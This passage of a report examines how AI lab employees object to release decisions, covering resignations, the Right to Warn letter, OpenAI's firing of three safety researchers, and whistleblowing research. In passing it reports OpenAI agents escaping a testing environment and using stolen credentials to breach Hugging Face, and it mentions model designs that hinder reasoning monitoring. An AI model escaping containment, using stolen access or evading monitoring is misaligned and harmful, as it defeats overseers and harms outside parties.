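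| The risk estimate is certainly too low | A fair process still helps | A fair process does little if she also sees the release as a moral matter |
| The risk estimate may be right, but imposing the risk is wrong | A fair process still helps, though the result may matter more to her | A fair process has little or no effect on whether she accepts the release |

Many safety researchers who oppose a launch are probably in the second row. Almost everyone agrees that a company shouldn't release a model that is likely to kill people, so a researcher who is sure that a model is likely to do so has a moral conviction against releasing it, much as the students had one once they knew the man was guilty. But her conviction depends on a factual belief, so good evidence could change it, and carefully repeating her tests would do more than a longer hearing. Repeating the tests would do much less for someone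 in the third row, who isn't disputing them.

Objections will often combine a moral conviction with an estimate of the risk. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* argues that people judging whether a risk is acceptable consider how serious the danger is, who bears it, who benefits, and whether those affected had a part in the decision. An employee may not know how much she would still object if her estimate of the danger were lower.

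A factual objection can also turn into a moral one. Skitka and colleagues report that strong emotions predict growing moral conviction more reliably than beliefs about harm do. A committee that angers the researcher by brushing her off might therefore turn a dispute about test results into one about right and wrong, which is much harder to settle. If so, a fair hearing would help most early, before she sees the release as a moral issue. This is speculative, because the studies of emotion dealt with political questions, not with how employers treat their staff.

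Once she sees it that way, respect may not be what she is missing. According to group value theory, a hearing works by showing people that their group values them. But in Novak and Skitka's three studies of 984 people in the United States and India, moral convictions were associated with people's sense of individual identity, not their sense of belonging to a group. *Morality and Justice* (Skitka, Bauman and Mullen, 2016) also suggests that people are more likely to judge fairness in moral terms once they have met their basic material and social needs. Well-paid researchers whose colleagues respect them have usually met those needs.

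Moral conviction also makes people more likely to act. Skitka and colleagues describe three studies at universities, on a graduate assistants' strike, a faculty unionisation drive and a compulsory exam. People with stronger moral convictions intended to do more for their side because they felt obliged to, not because they thought it would work. A lab employee with strong moral objections might likewise resign or speak out even if they expected it to change nothing.

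Executives can have moral convictions too. One who believes that delaying a model will lead to deaths, because the model would speed up medical research, may think the right result justifies a rushed review. Skitka and colleagues conclude that people tolerate almost any means, including lying, to reach an end they think is morally right. Such convictions can therefore make executives less committed to the fair process they are supposed to provide.

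None of these studies surveyed AI lab staff. Most participants were students, online volunteers or members of the public, and few had any expertise in the question they were asked about. A lab could learn more with a short anonymous survey before each major release, run by an outside organisation so that staff don't have to reveal moral objections to their employer. Staff would say whether they oppose the release, how sure they are of the risk estimate, how much their view rests on moral conviction, and how fair the process has been so far. After the decision, they would say in a second survey whether they accept it. With enough answers over several releases, the lab could see whether staff who had thought the process was fair were more likely to accept decisions they opposed, and whether that held for those with moral objections.

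## What have lab staff objected to when they resigned or protested?

Resignation posts and open letters are a poor substitute for a survey like that, but staff do use them to say what they think went wrong. One way to classify their complaints is by whether a fairer procedure would have answered them, even if the decision had been the same. A complaint is about the process if it would have, and about the outcome if the person would have objected anyway. Many complaints are about both, and people rarely say which part mattered more.

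### A board that gave almost no reasons

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fortune (2025) attributes the decision to concerns about his leadership and his communication with the board, particularly about AI safety. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter even though he had voted as a director to remove Altman. Altman returned as chief executive within a week.

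In their letter to the board, OpenAI staff objected to "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" and told the directors that they had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations. These complaints were about process, but the staff demanded a different outcome and didn't offer to stay if the board produced its evidence. Many also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because his removal endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The letter carried the signatories' names, so refusing to sign can't have been easy.

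Even with those complications, the revolt counts against the idea that staff mainly need a neutral decision-maker. OpenAI's independent directors held no equity, had a clear legal right to dismiss the chief executive, and were supposed to put the nonprofit's mission before profit, yet almost all the staff rejected their decision. Without reasons to assess, employees could hardly tell a principled decision from a power struggle, and most sided with the person they already trusted. They may never have got a full explanation. According to Tech Brew's summary of *New Yorker* reporting, an independent investigation into the allegations against Altman didn't produce a written report.

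### Leaving OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike, who co-led the team that OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power, resigned in May 2024. He said he had disagreed with the leadership about its priorities until they reached a breaking point. He complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", a phrase quoted in the headline of Goldman and Kahn (2024), *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Lawfare also quotes him as saying that his team had been "struggling for compute".

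Leike's complaint was mostly about the outcome, because he wanted the company to spend its computing power and attention differently. He mentioned safety "processes", but he seems to have had a hearing, since he had evidently argued with the leadership for a long time and lost. The lapsed promise makes his complaint partly procedural, because keeping announced commitments is part of consistency. Tech Brew reports the *New Yorker*'s finding that the team got only about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power.

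In reply, Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. Lawfare concluded that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. That could explain why the team got too few chips, but the company's products needed the same chips, and executives who took the risk seriously might still have put the products first.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting in OpenAI's governance and safety teams, had announced his resignation a month earlier. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* quotes his later explanation that he had stopped believing OpenAI "would behave responsibly" as it tried to build artificial general intelligence. His main objection was therefore to decisions that OpenAI hadn't made yet. This distrust comes closer than most of these complaints to denying the company's right to decide.

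He also complained about process. He told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and said the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. A fairer system for approving papers might have dealt with this complaint, but it probably wouldn't have restored his confidence in the company.

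Kokotajlo's departure also revealed one reason the public had heard so little from employees who had left earlier. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements that permanently barred them from criticising the company or mentioning the agreement. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused so that he could still criticise the company, though he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

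The day after *Vox* published an investigation into the agreements, Altman said that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he hadn't known about the clause that allowed it, but *Vox* then reported evidence that he and other senior leaders had approved it. OpenAI released most former employees from the restriction and said it would drop it from its standard agreements. Anthropic also removed similar terms from its severance agreements.

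AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's agreements. Their lack of public complaints before May 2024 is therefore very weak evidence that they accepted the company's decisions. Some pressure may have outlasted the agreements. The writer Gwern argues that in July 2025 OpenAI could still stop former staff from ever selling their shares, which would give them a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

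In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism, to create anonymous reporting processes, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

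The signatories' complaint is almost purely about process. The companies could have granted every request without changing a single release, and the signatories could still have opposed those releases. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also pointed to its anonymous hotline, then about two months old, and its new Safety and Security Committee. Daniel Ziegler, a signatory who had left OpenAI in 2021, answered that outsiders still couldn't easily tell how seriously the company took its commitments. Google didn't respond to requests for comment.

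### From the Pentagon agreement to the July letter

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March 2026, about a week after the company announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. She wrote that AI has an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She called her objection "a governance concern first and foremost", because OpenAI had rushed the announcement without defining the guardrails.

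Kalinowski made the clearest complaint about process of anyone who resigned, though she might have rejected the use of AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons after any amount of deliberation. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out both. Altman had already conceded that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement, so he and Kalinowski partly agreed about what had gone wrong.

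Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, had resigned a month earlier for reasons that are much harder to classify. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" and, according to 10News, suggested that it was difficult to make sure an organisation's principles guided its actions. That could be a complaint about how Anthropic made decisions, about the decisions themselves, or about working life in general.

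In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the leading labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). This is a complaint about the outcome, and no lab could answer it fully by improving its own safety review, because a lab that gave every signatory a hearing would still face competitors that hadn't slowed down.

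It is also unclear how many signatories were dissenting from their employers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, groups Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with more than a thousand researchers, apparently the people who signed. If these leaders did sign, employees took little risk by joining them. The 1,300 names would then be better evidence of how many people want a coordinated slowdown than of how many reject their own company's decisions. Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, is more suspicious, pointing out that such a slowdown would require competitors to collude in ways that would otherwise be inappropriate.

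Staff pressure seems to have had some effect. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, partly in response to these concerns, while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra.

### Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked for three years, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, on pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. He wrote on X that neither company was "acting responsibly", and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

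Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different things. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which better information and more discussion might conceivably help with. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. If he is right, Anthropic's employees can be thoroughly informed and still take part in something he considers reckless, so a fairer hearing there would not have met his objection. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he described the companies' safety work as inadequate to the pressure on it, but not as fake.

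Where people go next is a clue to what they objected to. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and two signatories of the Right to Warn letter, Ziegler and William Saunders, also work there now. They presumably thought a different company could do the work acceptably. Coxon said he was leaving the industry, which fits an objection to what all the leading labs are doing.

Executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, since more powerful models seem better at following users' intentions most of the time. Nolan notes that the consequences can be worse when those models go wrong. The executives' argument also doesn't address the race, which was Coxon's main complaint about Anthropic.

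David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI, which he explained in *The Atlantic* in October, is especially relevant to procedural fairness because he helped write the company's safety procedures. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major releases. He agreed with others who left that the companies weren't nearly careful enough, but he thought the deeper problem was the culture rather than particular rules.

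Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the employee's criticism of OpenAI's habit of releasing models and then fixing what goes wrong. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the models improve. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. He said that in three and a half years he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe.

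Much of this concerns process, mainly the criteria Leventhal calls accuracy and correctability. Robinson thought the company lacked the expertise to make good safety decisions and the time to correct its habits. He thought about staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider any. An employee in that position can have a formal right to raise a concern but find that nobody has time to discuss it.

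Other OpenAI staff had described a similar rush two years earlier. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. "We basically failed at the process", one person told the newspaper. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In reply to Robinson, OpenAI said that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was strengthening security and monitoring and working more with outside evaluators. Those measures address some of his safety worries. But Robinson had concluded that much of the solution had to be stronger incentives "from outside the company", which OpenAI can't provide through measures it chooses for itself.

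### Sorting the complaints

The table classifies each complaint by what the people themselves emphasised.

| Case | What they said | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff, November 2023 | The board "never provided any written evidence" | Process, though they demanded a different outcome |
| Kokotajlo, April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly" | Both: the company's expected conduct, and limits on publishing |
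| Leike, May 2024 | Safety had lost out to "shiny products" | Outcome, with a lapsed promise behind it |
| Right to Warn letter, June 2024 | Companies should support open criticism | Process |
| Sharma, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | Too general to classify |
| Kalinowski, March 2026 | The issues "deserved more deliberation than they got" | Process, with concerns about how the military would use AI |
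| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The labs need tools to slow automated AI development | Outcome |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Both companies are "gambling with our lives" | Outcome |
| Robinson, October 2026 | Staff "seldom had the chance to consider big changes" | Both, with more emphasis on process |

Staff often objected to process, but only some of their complaints were about fairness to staff. The Right to Warn signatories wanted to be able to speak, and Kokotajlo thought the company was discouraging colleagues from publishing. Kalinowski and Robinson cared more about whether the company took enough time and knew enough to decide well. A forty-minute hearing like the hypothetical researcher's would do more to address complaints about being able to speak than complaints about how well the company decided.

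Hardly any of these people objected to a particular safety review, as the researcher does. Most objected to a company's priorities, a contract, a culture or the race to build AI. That may be because staff usually accept individual reviews, because confidentiality stops them from describing the ones they reject, or because a single bad review seldom makes anyone resign.

The people in the table are also a small and unusual selection. Gizmodo lists several safety leaders who have left OpenAI since 2024, some of whom had no public quarrel with the company. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for more powerful AI, said in October 2024 that he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. An employee who quietly moves to another job because she thinks the safety review is a sham wouldn't appear in the table.

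Stated reasons may be incomplete too. The journalist Jacob Silverman called resignation letters "de facto cover letters" for the next job, according to Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026). After Robinson's essay, online critics demanded that people who resign over conscience disclose how much equity they hold and how much they have sold. Robinson admitted hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak out was his alone. The critics are right to question motives, but rich people can still accurately describe a bad safety culture. Kokotajlo and Coxon took a financial risk by leaving as they did, which makes their stated reasons more believable.

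None of this testimony measures how fair the staff as a whole think the process is. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, covered a government-commissioned report that found significant safety concerns among workers at leading AI companies. But an employee can worry about safety and still think her company decides fairly. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad, but the survey polled the field in general and asked about risk, not about how employers make decisions.

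### Why others stayed

More senior people had been giving warnings like Coxon's since 2023 (Fortune, 2026), but public agreement from current employees was more unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

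Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He said researchers had only methods that could "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour. Both men still worked at Anthropic when they posted.

Hubinger and Marks confirmed much of what Coxon said about the danger, but they may not be dissenters in the same sense. Someone can think that AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone and still think that Anthropic should keep building it, if she expects the danger to be greater without Anthropic. She then agrees with the company's decision and doesn't need a fair process to accept it.

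Fear of worse rivals is the most explicit reason. Coxon described it as the theory behind Anthropic's whole strategy, and Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. But Marks was explaining what companies do, and he may have other reasons for staying. The theory also doesn't easily explain why people stay at several competing labs, since they can't all be working for the most responsible one. Neel Nanda signed the Right to Warn letter while working at Google DeepMind and still leads a team there.

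How much influence people had over safety explains more of the cases. Hubinger and Marks lead teams whose job is to make AI safer, so by leaving they would give up a chance to reduce the danger they describe. Coxon's work in pretraining made models more capable, so if he thought the race was reckless, he was adding to it. People with similar fears could reasonably make opposite choices because they had different jobs. Leike and Robinson had safety jobs but left after concluding that they couldn't get enough done, Leike for lack of computing power and Robinson for lack of time. Hirschman's account of exit and voice roughly predicts this, since people have less reason to stay and argue when arguing stops working.

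There is much less sign that staff stay because they think the process is fair. In the posts that Nolan quotes, neither Hubinger nor Marks mentions a fair hearing or a trustworthy review. Both criticised their employer's prospects publicly under their own names, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates a good deal of open disagreement. That tolerance may make staying easier, but it also gives safety staff more influence, so it is hard to separate the two explanations. Four of the Right to Warn signatories signed anonymously while working at OpenAI, so fear of the consequences evidently didn't make them leave either.

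Pay is harder to assess because few people would give it as their reason for staying. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so pay didn't keep him, though it could still keep others. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of up to about $2 trillion, and *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives 19 November as the date of its public offering. Companies usually stop employees from selling their shares for some months after a listing. If many safety staff leave soon after that restriction ends, pay was probably keeping them. If most stay, influence and fear of rivals will look like better explanations.

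## What does OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers show?

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The three researchers say the company's reasons were pretexts, and that it was punishing them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers.

Two of the three researchers, Korbak and Balesni, had helped investigate a security breach by OpenAI's own AI agents. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of these agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third researcher, Wang, was a program manager on the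 safety team, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

All three also wanted models to stay "monitorable". Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or monitoring software can check it for signs of trouble. On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a design that made this reasoning harder to follow.

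### From a leak to three dismissals

OpenAI apparently treated the article as a leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that the security team then called the three into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and asked to see their chats on the messaging app Signal. The company suspected them of passing design details, partly through self-deleting messages, to an outside safety researcher who worked at the time for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

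On 8 October the three published their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. OpenAI replied the next day that it had fired them after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out".

OpenAI has not published its case against each researcher. The allegations below come from the researchers' accounts of what the company told them and from later press reports.

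| | Alleged breach | Answer | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; disappearing Signal messages to the Redwood researcher | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing | The rules for METR's investigation, and any surviving messages |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking; disappearing messages | He never shared company intellectual property, he kept his managers informed, and he removed sensitive details | The documents he sent and the approvals he got |
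| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting; she had asked IT to remove it, opened the email by accident and told the executive within minutes | IT requests, mailbox logs and her message to the executive |

Wang's case should be the easiest to check, because most of what she says in her defence would have left records. If those records support her, firing her for one accidental click looks very harsh. But OpenAI said that all three had violated its policies more than once, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Either there is a second allegation against Wang that she hasn't publicly answered, and may never have heard, or the company's statement was imprecise. Press accounts also differ on whether Wang's Signal chats included disappearing messages. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and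 ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes them in the chats of all three, while Punto Informatico's *OpenAI: ricercatori licenziati per aver usato Signal?* (2026) links only Korbak and Balesni to them.

Korbak's case depends on what he was allowed to discuss with the Redwood researcher. Punto Informatico reports that METR had hired the researcher to speed up its analysis of the agents' logs. OpenAI had also let people from METR and Redwood examine some internal records. Korbak therefore had good reason to talk to him about the Hugging Face incident, but perhaps none to talk about Astra's design. The researcher denies receiving sensitive information from Korbak or Balesni, or giving any to *The Information*.

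Balesni had been arguing inside the company against designs that are harder to monitor. He posted an article by the same outside researcher in OpenAI's Slack and then sent executives a similar proposal. According to Punto Informatico, he shared the proposal with the researcher only after OpenAI had cleared it and he had removed confidential details. If a manager did approve that document, any breach must have involved something else he sent or said.

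OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's main recommendations to let outside auditors into the company, keep models monitorable and protect open discussion. But OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about whether the researchers mishandled anything, how clear the rules were, and why the company fired them. The public doesn't know what information was involved or who decided on the dismissals. OpenAI also gave no direct answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had violated and how it protects staff who raise safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

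### Was the process fair?

The evidence on voice is the most damaging to OpenAI, though almost all of it comes from the people it fired. Korbak says the company gave him the reason orally, with "no details on what I said or did or when", and put nothing in writing. An employee who doesn't know which message was the problem can't explain it. The September meetings may have given the three researchers a chance to answer questions, but an employee can unlock a phone for the security team without hearing the accusation. Notes from those meetings would show what investigators asked and whether they put their conclusions to the researchers before the company decided.

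Korbak and colleagues also complain that nobody ever raised with them an allegation about a shared "board-level memo", which they list among the rumours circulating at OpenAI. If the allegation was one of OpenAI's reasons for firing them, the company denied them a hearing on a serious charge. Investigators had no duty to ask about it if it was only office gossip, although managers should still have corrected it if they knew it was false. The written grounds for the decision, if any exist, would show whether the allegation was a reason.

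The researchers argue that OpenAI was inconsistent because it fired them for conduct it had considered normal a month earlier. They also say that the company was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". If so, it is harder to believe that Korbak broke a clear rule, but also harder for him to show that he had clear permission. Dated copies of the policies would help, but it would be more useful to know how OpenAI had treated other staff who used disappearing messages with outsiders, and whether it had warned anyone before it started firing people.

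One partial precedent is OpenAI's firing of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The firing could show that OpenAI has long treated unauthorised sharing as grounds for dismissal. But *OpenAI 8: The Right to Warn* relates his claim that the company told him he was fired, rather than just warned, because of a separate memo he had written about security. If that is true, the precedent supports the critics, because a less outspoken employee would have been punished much less severely for the same leak.

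Neutrality is hard to assess without knowing who made the decision. OpenAI's own security team investigated a leak that had embarrassed the company. Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a guard then took his badge and walked him out. That doesn't establish that the head of safety made the decision. In Wang's case, neutrality would also depend on whether the executive whose email she opened took part in the decision. Bot Mutiny found no report, as of 11 October, that anyone outside the company had tested either side's account.

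As for correctability, the researchers didn't ask for their jobs back in their letter to the oversight bodies. Balesni separately invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns. In its public reply, OpenAI repeated its conclusion without giving new details. The board could still offer a real appeal, even if none of the three wanted to return, by asking a lawyer with no ties to management to examine the evidence and hear them, and then publishing at least whether the findings held up.

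### Retaliation or enforcement?

A real breach wouldn't rule out retaliation. A company that wanted to get rid of a critic would look for a genuine violation, and most people who handle confidential material every day have probably committed one. The fact that all three had recently spoken publicly about safety or slowing down doesn't prove retaliation either. Safety staff who work with evaluators talk to outsiders far more than most engineers do, so strict enforcement of information rules would affect them more even if nobody minded their opinions.

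The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated any product engineers it caught sharing equally sensitive information. If it only warned them, it is much more likely that the researchers' dismissal was retaliation, whereas if it fired them too, it is much more likely that the company was enforcing its rules. Only OpenAI has those records, and even they might not settle the question, because managers can have both motives at once.

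The public evidence is weak and mixed. The three say that 394 OpenAI employees signed the July letter calling for tools to slow AI development, and OpenAI hasn't fired most of them. But Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the letter made popular, and a company could discourage dissent among its staff by punishing only a few prominent people.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) emphasises the timing. OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, which promised outside auditors, two days before the company dismissed the researchers, one of whom was its contact for an outside evaluator. The authors include a former lab employee and people who help AI whistleblowers, so they aren't neutral, but the contrast between the promise and the dismissals is real. It isn't strong evidence of motive, though, because the leak investigation was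 already under way in September, and a company trying to escape scrutiny quietly would have been unlikely to dismiss them so soon after signing the accord. Free Press Journal adds that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, which may well have made the security team stricter with everyone.

Confidentiality makes the dispute harder to resolve. If OpenAI said which facts about Astra someone had leaked, it would confirm that those facts were true. It may also owe its former staff some privacy, and anything it says about them could end up in court. The researchers can't publish confidential documents to prove that the documents were harmless. If the Signal messages were automatically deleted, neither side can produce them.

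But confidentiality doesn't justify everything OpenAI has kept back. The three already know what they sent, so OpenAI could have explained its decision to them privately in writing without revealing any secret. It could also name the policies they broke without describing the information. Fear of a lawsuit is a weak reason for silence too. In a 2000 study of nearly a thousand people who had recently lost their jobs, Allan Lind, Jerald Greenberg and colleagues found that those who felt badly treated during the dismissal were far more likely to make a claim against their employer.

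Constantin reports that 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions on 29 October, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. An answer to that would help to test whether OpenAI applies its rules consistently, but the members would also need to ask about people who had mishandled information without criticising the company.

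### What colleagues learn from watching

People judge an employer partly by how it treats others. In *Survivors' Reactions to Layoffs* (1987), the psychologist Joel Brockner and colleagues used an experiment and a workplace survey to study people who had kept their jobs when others lost theirs. The survivors reacted worst when they identified with those who had lost their jobs and thought them poorly compensated. In the experiment their work suffered, and in the survey they felt less committed to the company. OpenAI's remaining safety researchers presumably identify with Korbak, Wang and Balesni more than its sales staff do, so the dismissals may do the most damage among the people whose warnings the company most needs.

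Other research suggests the effect could be smaller, or even favourable to management. In a 1998 experiment by Lind, Laura Kray and Leigh Thompson, people judged an authority much more by unfair treatment they had suffered themselves than by unfair treatment others described. An employee whose own manager listens to her may therefore not change her view of management much because of a colleague's thread on X. Linda Treviño and Gail Ball (1992) found that people who observed unethical behaviour thought management fairer when it punished the offender harshly, so colleagues who believe OpenAI's account might be relieved that it acted.

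This research doesn't establish the chilling effect that the letter alleges. Korbak and colleagues wrote that communications about their firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They may well know, since they probably still have friends at the company, but they gave no examples or numbers, no longer worked there, and had an interest in the claim. Forlini reports continued controversy among OpenAI staff, which suggests that at least some were still willing to argue about it.

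A real test would compare, before and after 1 October, how many safety concerns staff raised, how often they contacted outside evaluators, and what they said in an anonymous survey. Even a sharp drop in concerns raised would be hard to interpret. The House Democrats wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models, so staff may have had fewer new results to worry about.

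Staff also learn from how executives respond to warnings. The same lawmakers, citing the *New York Times*, wrote that months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had told executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. A colleague who heard about that exchange could conclude that speaking up is useless and stay quiet, even if she thought it was safe to speak.

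Vague reasons for a dismissal probably discourage more behaviour than clear ones. Suppose the researcher in the invented case wants an outside evaluator to repeat her tests before the launch. If she knew that OpenAI had fired Korbak for revealing a particular design, she could call the evaluator and avoid mentioning designs. If she knows only that the firing had something to do with how he talked to METR, the safe choice is not to call, or to wait for written permission that may arrive after the release.

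The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could do this without discussing their case. The researchers also feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. METR still works with OpenAI as one of its embedded assessors, but staff need to know what they may tell METR.

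## When do employees report inside the company, and when do they go outside?

An employee who isn't sure what she may tell METR can keep quiet, take her worry to the company, or take it to a government. Research on whistleblowing (reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act) covers all three choices, but mostly in cases of fraud, theft and other misconduct, where the person reporting believes somebody broke a rule.

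### Deciding to report

Near and Miceli (1985), in *Organizational dissidence*, modelled whistleblowing as a series of steps, and many later studies use their model. An employee first notices something that seems illegal, immoral or illegitimate. She judges whether it is serious enough to report, and then chooses whom to tell. The organisation may correct the problem or carry on, and it may thank her, ignore her or punish her. She then reacts, sometimes by reporting again to somebody else.

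The researcher in the invented case has been through these stages, and the release committee overruled her. She now has to choose again whether to report inside or outside the company, knowing how the committee handled her concern. If the committee's explanation convinced her that the behaviour wasn't dangerous, she may have nothing left to report. If it gave no reasons, she will probably still think the behaviour is just as dangerous, and see less point in going back to the committee.

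Many employees report a problem outside the company only after trying to raise it internally. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays for information about financial misconduct, and three-quarters of the people it rewarded had first tried to raise the problem at work, according to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* (2025). That figure leaves out people whose companies fixed the problem, since they had no reason to go to the regulator. AIWI expects a similar pattern at AI labs, because researchers already settle most things by discussion.

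Employees may use an internal channel without trusting it. One lab insider told AIWI that an official report would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another didn't know the company's procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. AIWI chose these quotations while campaigning for companies to publish their policies, so they are weak evidence of how common such views are.

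### Fair channels and the number of complaints

In 2010 the accounting researcher Deborah Seifert and colleagues tested whether fairness encourages internal reporting. They gave internal auditors and management accountants a case of financial statement fraud and varied how fair the company's whistleblowing arrangements were. Participants thought an accountant was more likely to report the fraud internally when the procedure was fair, when managers treated whistleblowers well, and when the outcome was fair. A 2011 survey of American workers by the management scholar Muel Kaptein fits this result. Employees who rated the ethical culture more highly on several measures were more inclined to tell management or call the company hotline, and less inclined to go outside the company or do nothing.

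Both studies asked people what they or someone else would do, and didn't measure actual reporting. *The Construction of a Whistle‐Blowing Protocol for Audit Organisations* makes this important criticism of Seifert's experiment. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totalling 18,781 people. Personal traits, working conditions and the nature of the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to whether people said they would report than to whether they had actually reported. Someone who only imagines reporting to the head of compliance doesn't have to work with the accused the next day. Fair procedures therefore probably increase real reports by less than Seifert's experiment suggests, though how much less is hard to estimate. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, complained that scholars had kept repeating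 the worry about intentions since 2005 but had done little to test it.

The best evidence on real reports comes from Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020). A firm that runs whistleblowing hotlines for other companies gave them records of more than a million internal reports at roughly a thousand American public companies. Companies with more internal reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. In a 2018 summary of the research, they estimated that a company whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

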